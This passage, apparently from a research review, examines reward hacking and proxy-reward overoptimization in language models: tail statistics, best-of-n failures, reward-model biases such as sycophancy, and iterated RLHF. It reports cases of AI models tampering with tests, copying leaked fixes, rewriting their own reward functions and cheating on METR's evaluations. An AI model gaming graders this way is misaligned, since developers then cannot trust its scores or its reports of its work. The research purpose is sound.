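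Later experiments with language models do not show a simple relationship between capability and reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold similar to those of 2022. In one coding environment, visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that could also reason about the evaluator when researchers probed them. However, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents tended to have smaller gaps between their public and held-out test results. Even the strongest had some gap, and nearly all the agents did well on the public tests, so those scores alone were not enough to tell good programs from bad ones.

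*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests how both patterns could arise. Two small language models solved coding problems properly for a period, then returned to hacking. On easier problems, one of them never returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Greater capability makes both exploits and honest solutions easier to find, and training favours whichever earns more reward. Developers often train their most capable models on the hardest problems, so reward from honest solutions may remain scarce.

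### Limited search, closeness and updated proxies

Supporters of proxy optimization have three replies. One is that the theorems concern complete optimization, and a limited search may never reach the worst errors. In the budget example, the optimizer can move 80% of the total budget before the true reward falls below its starting value. Marklund and colleagues proved a related result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits of information the designer provides, optimizing some proxy at some strength with a KL penalty improves on the best policy available without any information, provided that the policies tied for best are not all equally good in practice. Like the other existence results, this one does not identify which strength to use, and the abrupt drops of 2022 are a reason not to infer it from smaller models.

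Rare exploits can also become common under selection. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), language models trained on an artificial curriculum rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of held-out trials, and it is unclear whether they would do so under natural conditions. Even at a rate of 0.5%, best-of-1,000 sampling would include such an output 99% of the time, and that output would probably be selected because it sets its own reward.

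A closeness constraint limits exploits that are much rarer. An output that the reference policy writes once in a trillion times appears at most once in a billion times under best-of-1,000, whatever its score. This kind of limit applies even to a manipulative agent, if the agent's output probabilities obey it and the reference policy is not already manipulative. But it also excludes excellent outputs that the reference policy would almost never write. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a different constraint, which holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, any proxy gain is then a true gain, but the system has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

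The remaining reply is that developers can update the proxy as optimization proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the designer always chooses the attributes that currently add the most true reward per unit of resource. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only in order to increase one that the proxy includes. An inefficient system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in an included one, and the best worst-case strategy would be to switch it off immediately. The designer must also be able to change the proxy without interference from the system.

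In the budget example, a designer who checks after every 3 units of movement would see (1, 9), (4, 6) and (7, 3), then switch the proxy from a to b and return to (4, 6). From then on, the true reward stays between 4.38 and its maximum of 4.47. But to know when to switch, the designer has to know at each check which attribute matters more. This is information about the true reward, so the designer is no longer relying on the proxy alone. The designer also has to check often enough for the optimizer's speed, because after 9 units without a check, the system would already be at (10, 0).

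## Evidence on the tails of reward models

According to the tail theorems, the effect of strong optimization depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare. The first dispute about real reward models is therefore whether their errors are light-tailed. Most of the disagreement arises because researchers can easily sample a model's scores but can't observe its errors without labels.

### How to measure a tail

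A *quantile plot* compares a sample with a reference distribution, such as the normal. It plots the sorted scores against the values expected at the same ranks in a sample from the reference distribution. If the scores follow that distribution, the points lie on a straight line. If the largest scores are larger than expected, the right-hand end bends upwards. In a plot against the exponential distribution, a downward bend suggests a light tail and a steady upward bend suggests a heavy one.

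The *Hill estimator* summarizes the tail with a number instead of a plot. It is the average of log(uᵢ/u_{K+1}) over the K highest scores, u₁ to u_K, where u_{K+1} is the next highest. As the calculation moves to more extreme scores, the estimate settles near 1/a if scores exceed t with probability t⁻ᵃ, and keeps falling towards zero if the tail is light.

The estimate can fall slowly as the cutoff rises. For exponential scores of rate 1, its expected value is about 0.18 for the top 1% and 0.13 for the top 0.1%. For scores that exceed t with probability t⁻⁵, it is 0.20 for both. In a sample of 30,000, the top 0.1% contains only 30 scores and the standard error is about 0.04, so the exponential and power-law tails are hard to tell apart. The estimate also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 5 points to every exponential score doesn't change which answer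 best-of-n picks, but it nearly halves the estimate for the top 1%.

Neither method can measure scores too rare to appear in the sample. If one output in 100,000 had heavy-tailed errors, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none of them. But the theorem about heavy tails and KL divergence relies on outputs this rare.

### First measurements on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models from 2023–24, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 outputs of up to 133 tokens from a Llama 2 chat model, each starting with five random tokens.

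The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat outputs. For the chat outputs, the exponential quantile plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate did not stabilize, so neither indicated a heavy tail. The evidence was less clear for Starling's scores on random text, which were more extreme than a normal distribution predicts. One outlier stood apart on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chat outputs because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random text.

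Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring text directly. Their search method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24 under Starling, but the chat model would write it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model would have a KL divergence of about

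0.01 · (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats.

Its average score would rise by only about 0.03 points. (The printed formula gives 0.019, but the printed result is 0.026, apparently because of a sign error.) If scores are normally distributed, selecting the highest-scoring outputs with the same divergence would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. The discovered sequence, at a frequency of 1%, would have to score nearly 500 standard deviations above the average to match that. The search therefore found nothing close to the enormous scores at low divergence that the theorem requires, although a stronger search might.

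Kwa and colleagues caution that they measured the tail of the proxy reward U, not the tail of the error X. X and V could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in U, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely. If V is light-tailed, then a light-tailed U does imply a light-tailed X, because X = U − V and the difference between two light-tailed quantities is also light-tailed. The inference is especially secure when answers are simply right or wrong, because V is then 0 or 1 and X differs from U by at most 1.

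The second caveat is that texts of limited length have a maximum possible score, so no reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Developers could also make the tail light by clipping the scores, but this can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

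The tail of U cannot show whether best-of-n is safe, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. For example, if U is exponential with rate 1, it is light-tailed, but exp(U/2) is heavy-tailed, since it exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1. Best-of-n picks the same answer with either proxy. The relevant evidence is whether the top-ranked answers are good.

### Scores that crowd near a ceiling

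Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate a tail separately for each prompt and use the result to choose a selection rule. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap between a score and the ceiling as

P(1 − U ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ).

The larger κ is, the more answers score close to the ceiling. With κ = 1, one answer in ten is within 0.1 of the ceiling. With κ = 0.1, only one in 10 billion is. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy" tail, but in the tail theorems, a heavy-tailed score is one that can be far above all the others. With a large κ, the highest scores are common and close together, so an estimate of κ is no evidence for or against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues were looking for.

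The method estimates κ by applying a version of the Hill estimator to the gaps between the ceiling and the top √n of n scores. It then picks an answer at random, with weights that grow almost exponentially with the score when κ is small, as in the KL-penalized optimum, and almost linearly when κ is large, as in the pessimistic algorithm of Huang and colleagues. The estimate depends on where the researchers place the ceiling. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.9 contributes log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, if the ceiling is 1, but only 0.29 if the ceiling is 1.2.

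In the experiments, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B answered school and competition mathematics questions, and university questions in mathematics and chemistry. Four proxy reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored the answers. In a further test, a Pythia model responded to general instructions from AlpacaFarm, and another reward model supplied the true reward. On 500 of these prompts, with 1,024 answers each, the estimates of κ varied widely. As n rose to 1,024, best-of-n typically improved at first and then declined, while the pessimistic algorithm stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues report that their adaptive rule reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic algorithm and avoided the later decline of best-of-n.

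This is evidence that the adaptive rule works in these settings, but it doesn't show that the shape of the score distribution can tell us when to trust a proxy. Two reward models can have identical score distributions even if one ranks correct answers highest and the other ranks wrong answers highest. The rule also has parameters that developers must validate. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can mislead when scores form several clusters.

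### Accuracy among the highest scores

If answers are labeled as correct or incorrect, researchers can look at the scores of each group separately. Huang and colleagues did this in an appendix for one school mathematics problem, using answers from Gemma-2-2B and four reward models. They drew about 20,000 answers per prompt in their experiments. They suggest that some combinations of task and language model are closer to what a given reward model was trained on, and they expect best-of-n to work well for those combinations. The choice of reward model changed the result for Mistral-7B on school mathematics. Relative to the unoptimized model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 12% with the OASST reward model and raised it by 64% with ArmoRM.

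A plot for one problem can't show how common failures are. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures this more systematically with a statistic called *tail excess*, which is the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers to each prompt minus the average for all answers. It is negative when the top-scoring answers are worse on average than a random answer. Unlike the Hill estimator, tail excess uses only the ranks of the scores, so shifting or stretching the scores does not change it. It requires a true-reward label for every answer it counts.

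They applied it to a public collection with 32 labelled answers per prompt from four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, six had a negative tail excess for the top four answers, all in programming.

With one of these six, the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the first extra draw, and by n = 32 it had dropped by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Starling-7B appears from its name to be the reward model whose scores on chat outputs looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, or a close relative. The two results are compatible because the tasks and language models differ, but a light tail on chat text evidently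 did not make Starling-7B's scores safe to optimize on code.

Gui and colleagues then tested which statistics predict where limiting n helps. They chose a limit on one half of the data and checked it on the other, where it gave a statistically supported gain in only nine of 130 tests. The table gives each statistic's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the limit helped above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

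| Statistic | Area under the curve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Accuracy at ranking pairs of answers | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

Tail excess did not clearly predict better than ordinary ranking accuracy, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. But both statistics that use labels predicted far better than the one that uses only scores, which did not appear to predict better than chance. This is direct evidence against judging a proxy by the shape of its score distribution.

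In a controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored the same answers in different formats. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both question and answer, the accuracy of the highest-scoring of n answers on competition mathematics showed no statistically supported decline as n grew. When it was given the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points by n = 256. This decline largely disappeared when they masked the question but kept the normal chat format, so the missing question does not fully explain it. A change of format alone may therefore be enough to make the highest scores unreliable.

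These results cover only the budgets tested. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models give the same accuracy at every score rank except the top fraction δ, their best-of-n accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is 0.1%, the bound is 3 percentage points at n = 32 but 63 points at n = 1,000, so a test with 32 answers per prompt could easily miss a failure at n = 1,000.

Their simulations with independent errors and a bounded true reward show the same problem. When the error's tail fell like t⁻⁶ or more slowly, the true reward had started to fall by n = 512 in every case. With a tail like t⁻³⁰, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, even though the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward must eventually fall back to its starting average.

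### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. For large n, the highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small, but the standard deviation matters more as n grows because it is multiplied by √(2 log n).

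If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect side eventually wins. Setting the two maxima equal gives

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n),

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover rather than the exact best n, but report that it agreed well with the peaks in their simulations.

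The approximation can be poor. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 1, μ_w = 0 and σ_w = 1.3. Numerical integration gives these accuracies:

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 51% |

Accuracy peaks near n = 15, long before n*, and the two kinds of answer don't become equally likely to win until somewhat after n = 3,000. The formula correctly predicts that accuracy will start to fall, but a developer who sampled until n = 260 would already have lost 7 points of accuracy.

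Light tails do not prevent the decline. The earlier example of good and poor answers shows this when correct answers are worth 1 and incorrect ones 0. The errors are normal and average zero for both kinds, but they vary more for incorrect answers, so accuracy goes to zero as n grows.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in a public collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six open reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark. They report averages for three combinations of language model and mathematics dataset, which gives 18 comparisons across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. With one reward model, RAMO, the variance on school mathematics was 0.49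 for correct answers and 1.4 for incorrect ones. In about 71% of individual cases, correct answers scored higher on average and incorrect ones varied more.

Variance counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, but best-of-n selects only the highest score, so the 71% figure doesn't imply that best-of-n will soon fail on that share of problems. On school mathematics, incorrect answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores with all six reward models, so part of their extra variance was harmless. The normal distribution was also often a poor fit. For RAMO's scores on answers from Pythia-12B, a goodness-of-fit test accepted it 47% of the time for correct answers but less than 5% of the time for incorrect ones. The incorrect samples were probably larger, which makes a misfit easier to detect.

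Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls. With the Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 5% on the subset where the researchers identified reward hacking. This helps explain why the two October papers reported different results. Gui and colleagues found few failures, but they averaged over the prompts in each task and stopped at n = 32. Many of the declines Yano and colleagues observed occurred on individual problems at much larger n.

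Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early without labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for a prompt, assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*. For the reward model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the rule saved 32% of the computation at n = 8,192 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, but stopping at n = 32 would have given 19.0%. The rule seems to stop too late on these problems, as expected if n* overestimates the best n.

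The rule also relies on labels indirectly, because which of the two distributions represents the correct answers cannot be determined from a new prompt's scores alone. In the labelled collection, incorrect answers had the higher mean in about 11% of cases, which is reassuring for similar mathematics problems but is little evidence about other tasks.

### The measurement that would settle the question

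Only some of these methods can test whether high scores go to good answers.

| Work | What it measures | Labelled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Tail of the proxy reward | Not needed |
| Hsu and colleagues | Crowding of scores near a ceiling | Not needed for the estimate |
| Huang and colleagues | Scores of correct and incorrect answers | Needed |
| Gui and colleagues | Accuracy among the highest scores | Needed |
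| Yano and colleagues | Tails of correct and incorrect answers | Needed for the measurement, not for the stopping rule |

To test the assumption of independent, light-tailed error, researchers would need a large pool of answers to a single prompt, each labelled correct or incorrect. They could plot the logarithm of the fraction of answers that score above t against t, with separate curves for correct and incorrect answers. Independent error would give two curves of the same shape, one shifted sideways. Light tails would make both curves fall at least as steeply as a straight line. The variances that Yano and colleagues measured suggest that the shapes differ, at least on mathematics problems.

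Deciding whether best-of-n is safe up to a particular n takes fewer labels, because only the conditional mean at the highest scores matters. For n = 1,000, labeling the 50 highest-scoring of 10,000 answers to each prompt would cover nearly all the selection probability. Automatic checkers can supply these labels cheaply in mathematics and programming, but on open-ended tasks people would have to judge answers selected for their high reward-model scores. For reinforcement learning, the labeled answers would have to come from the trained policy.

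## Evidence on whether errors depend on quality and grow under optimization

Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward errors depend on quality, because overoptimization occurs even though the tails they measured looked light. They suggest that a policy that moves toward high errors may activate features in the reward model that make answers worse.

They say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, and that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too. A fall in true reward after a peak also suggests, but does not prove, that errors depend on quality. Under best-of-n, the true reward can fall for a while even when errors are independent and bounded, as in the example of the scoring glitch.

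If best-of-n does worse on average than a single draw, that is much stronger evidence that errors depend on quality, because errors independent of quality on each prompt cannot cause such a drop, however heavy their tails are. In programming tests by Gui and colleagues, best-of-32 with the Starling-7B reward model was much less accurate than a single draw, so the errors on those tasks must depend on quality.

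### Features that raise the score

Researchers can find out which features reward models overrate by changing one feature of an answer and seeing how the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user's opinion, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature. They also had the model rewrite the plain version, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both answers. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

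Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They strongly favored lists, but so did people, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not always an error. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With 100 pairs per feature, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 5 points, so small differences between features could be due to chance.

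The reward models may have picked up these preferences from slight imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train all four models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra examples in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, but this reduced the average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

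Human votes are an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since people can also like flattery. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Adding a phrase that expressed uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models usually preferred the one without such a phrase.

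Fein and colleagues also added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then sided with the user. Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
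| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

This error depends directly on quality, because on these prompts it raises the score of a wrong answer above that of a right one. It is also hard to remove. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about hedging, length and position by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. With the same method, they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without making the model worse in other ways, such as reducing its agreement with correct users.

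The direction of a bias can also change between generations of reward models. On school mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model favored padded correct answers, as earlier work on length bias would predict. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were instead more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the correct answer was padded.

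### Biases that add noise and biases that lower quality

Some biases waste optimization without making answers worse. Suppose that U = V + b·F, where F measures a feature of the answer and b is the weight that the reward model wrongly gives it. The covariance that decides whether the KL-penalized optimum improves is then

Cov(U, V) = Var(V) + b·Cov(F, V).

If F is independent of V, the bias acts as noise. If better answers tend to have less of the feature, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. When V and F are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and b is 2, the second term outweighs the first if the correlation between V and F is below −0.5.

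The average correlation of −0.12 that Bharadwaj and colleagues found looks mild by this standard, but it relates features to human choices on artificially rewritten pairs, so it may differ from the correlation between F and V among a policy's own answers. The average also hides differences between features and prompts. A preference for options in a certain position, which Fein and colleagues also found, is close to pure noise if the order is random. Whether agreement with the user helps or hurts depends on whether the user is right, so its average effect over all prompts is a poor measure of the damage it does when the user is wrong.

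To find out what a bias does under optimization, we have to optimize. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model with a KL penalty. In some runs they also subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

As the length penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and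 multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimization shifting from one bias to another. In their account, hedging takes up tokens and reward models score it lower, so a policy penalized for length drops it. This is plausible, but accuracy might also have fallen for a simpler reason, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

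A preference for brevity could also favor taking the user's side. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the rest. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change agreement with users.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all answers pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it left all four recent reward models with a negative correlation on general instructions, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so it would still be biased by length, but toward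 shorter answers. With one of the reward models, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points.

### Proxy and true reward as the policy moves

If reward errors grow under optimization, the gap between the proxy and the true reward should widen as the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model on new labels for the policy's current outputs should then narrow the gap. *Iterated RLHF* tests this by repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the reward model and optimizing again.

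In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied labels for 1,000 instructions per round and also measured true reward. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could move a long way. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

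In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every variant of the method tested.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, possibly just because there was more data. But training on only the latest round's labels, with the amount of data held constant, also prevented the collapse, so the source of the labels matters as well as their number. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one.

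Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy first fell and then rose at high KL divergences, most rapidly in the first round. This supports the view that errors grow as the policy moves, but the measure is indirect because similar score distributions do not imply similar rankings.

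Fresh labels did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had become less varied during the earlier optimization, which left later rounds with little to improve. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust choice.

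### Benchmark accuracy and results after optimization

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labeled answers. Whether that accuracy predicts the results of optimization depends on the method. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

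This is good evidence that accuracy carries over to light selection such as best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the reference policy. However, a correlation across reward models does not show that any one of them stays reliable as n increases.

Benchmark scores were less closely related to policy quality under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with low scores tended to produce poor policies, but all the well-matched ones scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different language model from the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The same reward model can therefore be a good proxy for one policy and a poor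 one for another, which we would expect if its errors depend on the outputs the policy produces.

Results from other benchmarks are less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. The two older benchmarks in its comparison reached at most 0.14. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the paper ranked only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with no relationship.

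Lamparth and colleagues proved that better statistics on a fixed test set cannot close this gap. Their proof considers corrections that remove one bias from a reward model, and changes only the reference policy while keeping the reward model, correction, true reward and test set the same. Depending on the reference policy, the same correction can produce a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a new bias with no improvement, or a plain loss. Every test-set statistic is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward of every answer. Telling the cases apart requires measurements on the optimized policies' outputs. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of these measurements to establish a clean improvement.

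### Rewards from tests and graders

Much current training computes the reward with a program instead of a reward model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual approach for software tasks. Developers take a bug report and its fix from a public project and restore the project to its state before the fix. The model gets the reward if its changes make a set of hidden tests pass. Passing the tests is still a proxy for a correct fix, and a model can sometimes pass by finding the original solution or tampering with the tests.

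Suppose the proxy reward U is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the true reward V is 1 if the solution is genuine and 0 otherwise. The error, U − V, can be +1 only when V is 0 and −1 only when V is 1. Such errors are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, but they cannot be independent of V unless they are always zero. Measuring tails is therefore irrelevant for rewards of this kind.

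Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a hard task are genuine solutions, 4% pass by an exploit and 95% fail. With a large enough n, best-of-n always returns an attempt that passes. This raises the score from 5% to 100%, but the rate of genuine solutions rises only from 1% to 20%, because one in five passing attempts is genuine. If an exploit is worse than a failure, for instance because someone then relies on broken code, the true reward can fall. If a genuine solution counts as 1, a failure as 0 and an exploit as −1, it drops from −0.03 to −0.6. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it may also increase the share of exploits among the attempts that pass.

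The gap between a current model's score and its capability can be very large. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

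| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. The evaluation did not examine how the model acquired the behavior, so it is not direct evidence about training. It does show that when an AI system exploits a grader this readily, interpreting its score requires someone to identify the exploits.

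Developers have reported the same problem during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi language model, describes a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. In software repair tasks, the model could obtain a published fix instead of working one out from the bug report. According to the report, training can reinforce such behavior and raise scores without improving performance on the task. The developers repeatedly removed the leaks they knew of and had another AI agent search for more, until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. This test is sensible, but it rules out only the exploits the agent could find.

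*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions left behind in their environments, both in training and on public benchmarks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments were merged during training, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. Some of these fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits. The paper still describes training as the real test of the environments, because increasingly capable agents were then trying to maximize the reward.

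These are the developers' own accounts, and none gives the true reward before and after the exploits were fixed, so we cannot tell how much quality was lost. The damage may also extend beyond the task. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models that learned to hack rewards in real coding environments also misbehaved more broadly, including by sabotage.

### Why training on reward models has worked anyway

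Despite these errors, training on reward models has improved assistants. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Reinforcement learning against any reasonably good, well-matched reward model raised this to about 60. The similar results across reward models suggest that modest optimization does not require an especially accurate proxy.

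Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty alone cannot explain this kind of success. One likely reason for the success is that developers do not rely on the proxy alone. Malik and colleagues trained with various settings and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the tests themselves, which is a form of early stopping that uses ground truth. A developer who saw only the proxy reward might have stopped at a worse point, so the gain of about 6 points is somewhat optimistic for that case.

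Fresh labels are another form of ground truth. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues introduced the iterated method in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, new gold labels in every round prevented the collapse. Human evaluation can serve the same purpose by catching a bad policy before release. When a program computes the reward, a developer can do this by reading the model's attempts and repairing the grader.

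Some of the success does not depend on such checks. In the runs of Lamparth and colleagues without a length penalty, 600 steps of training against a strong reward model left factual accuracy and stated confidence unchanged. The KL penalty and the limited amount of training may have been enough to avoid visible harm. Nobody needed to intervene with labels during those runs, but establishing that no harm had occurred required questions with known answers.

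None of these studies compares an assistant trained on a fixed proxy without outside checks to one trained with fresh labels and tested checkpoints, while keeping everything else the same. It is therefore unknown how much of the practical success comes from ground truth. The evidence so far is consistent with the claim that a good reward model can guide a limited amount of optimization, and that developers who want to go further have usually needed new information about the true reward.

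### The assumptions and the evidence

The table compares the main candidate assumptions with the evidence from current systems. Most of that evidence comes from open reward models and from tasks whose answers a program or a gold reward model can check.

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
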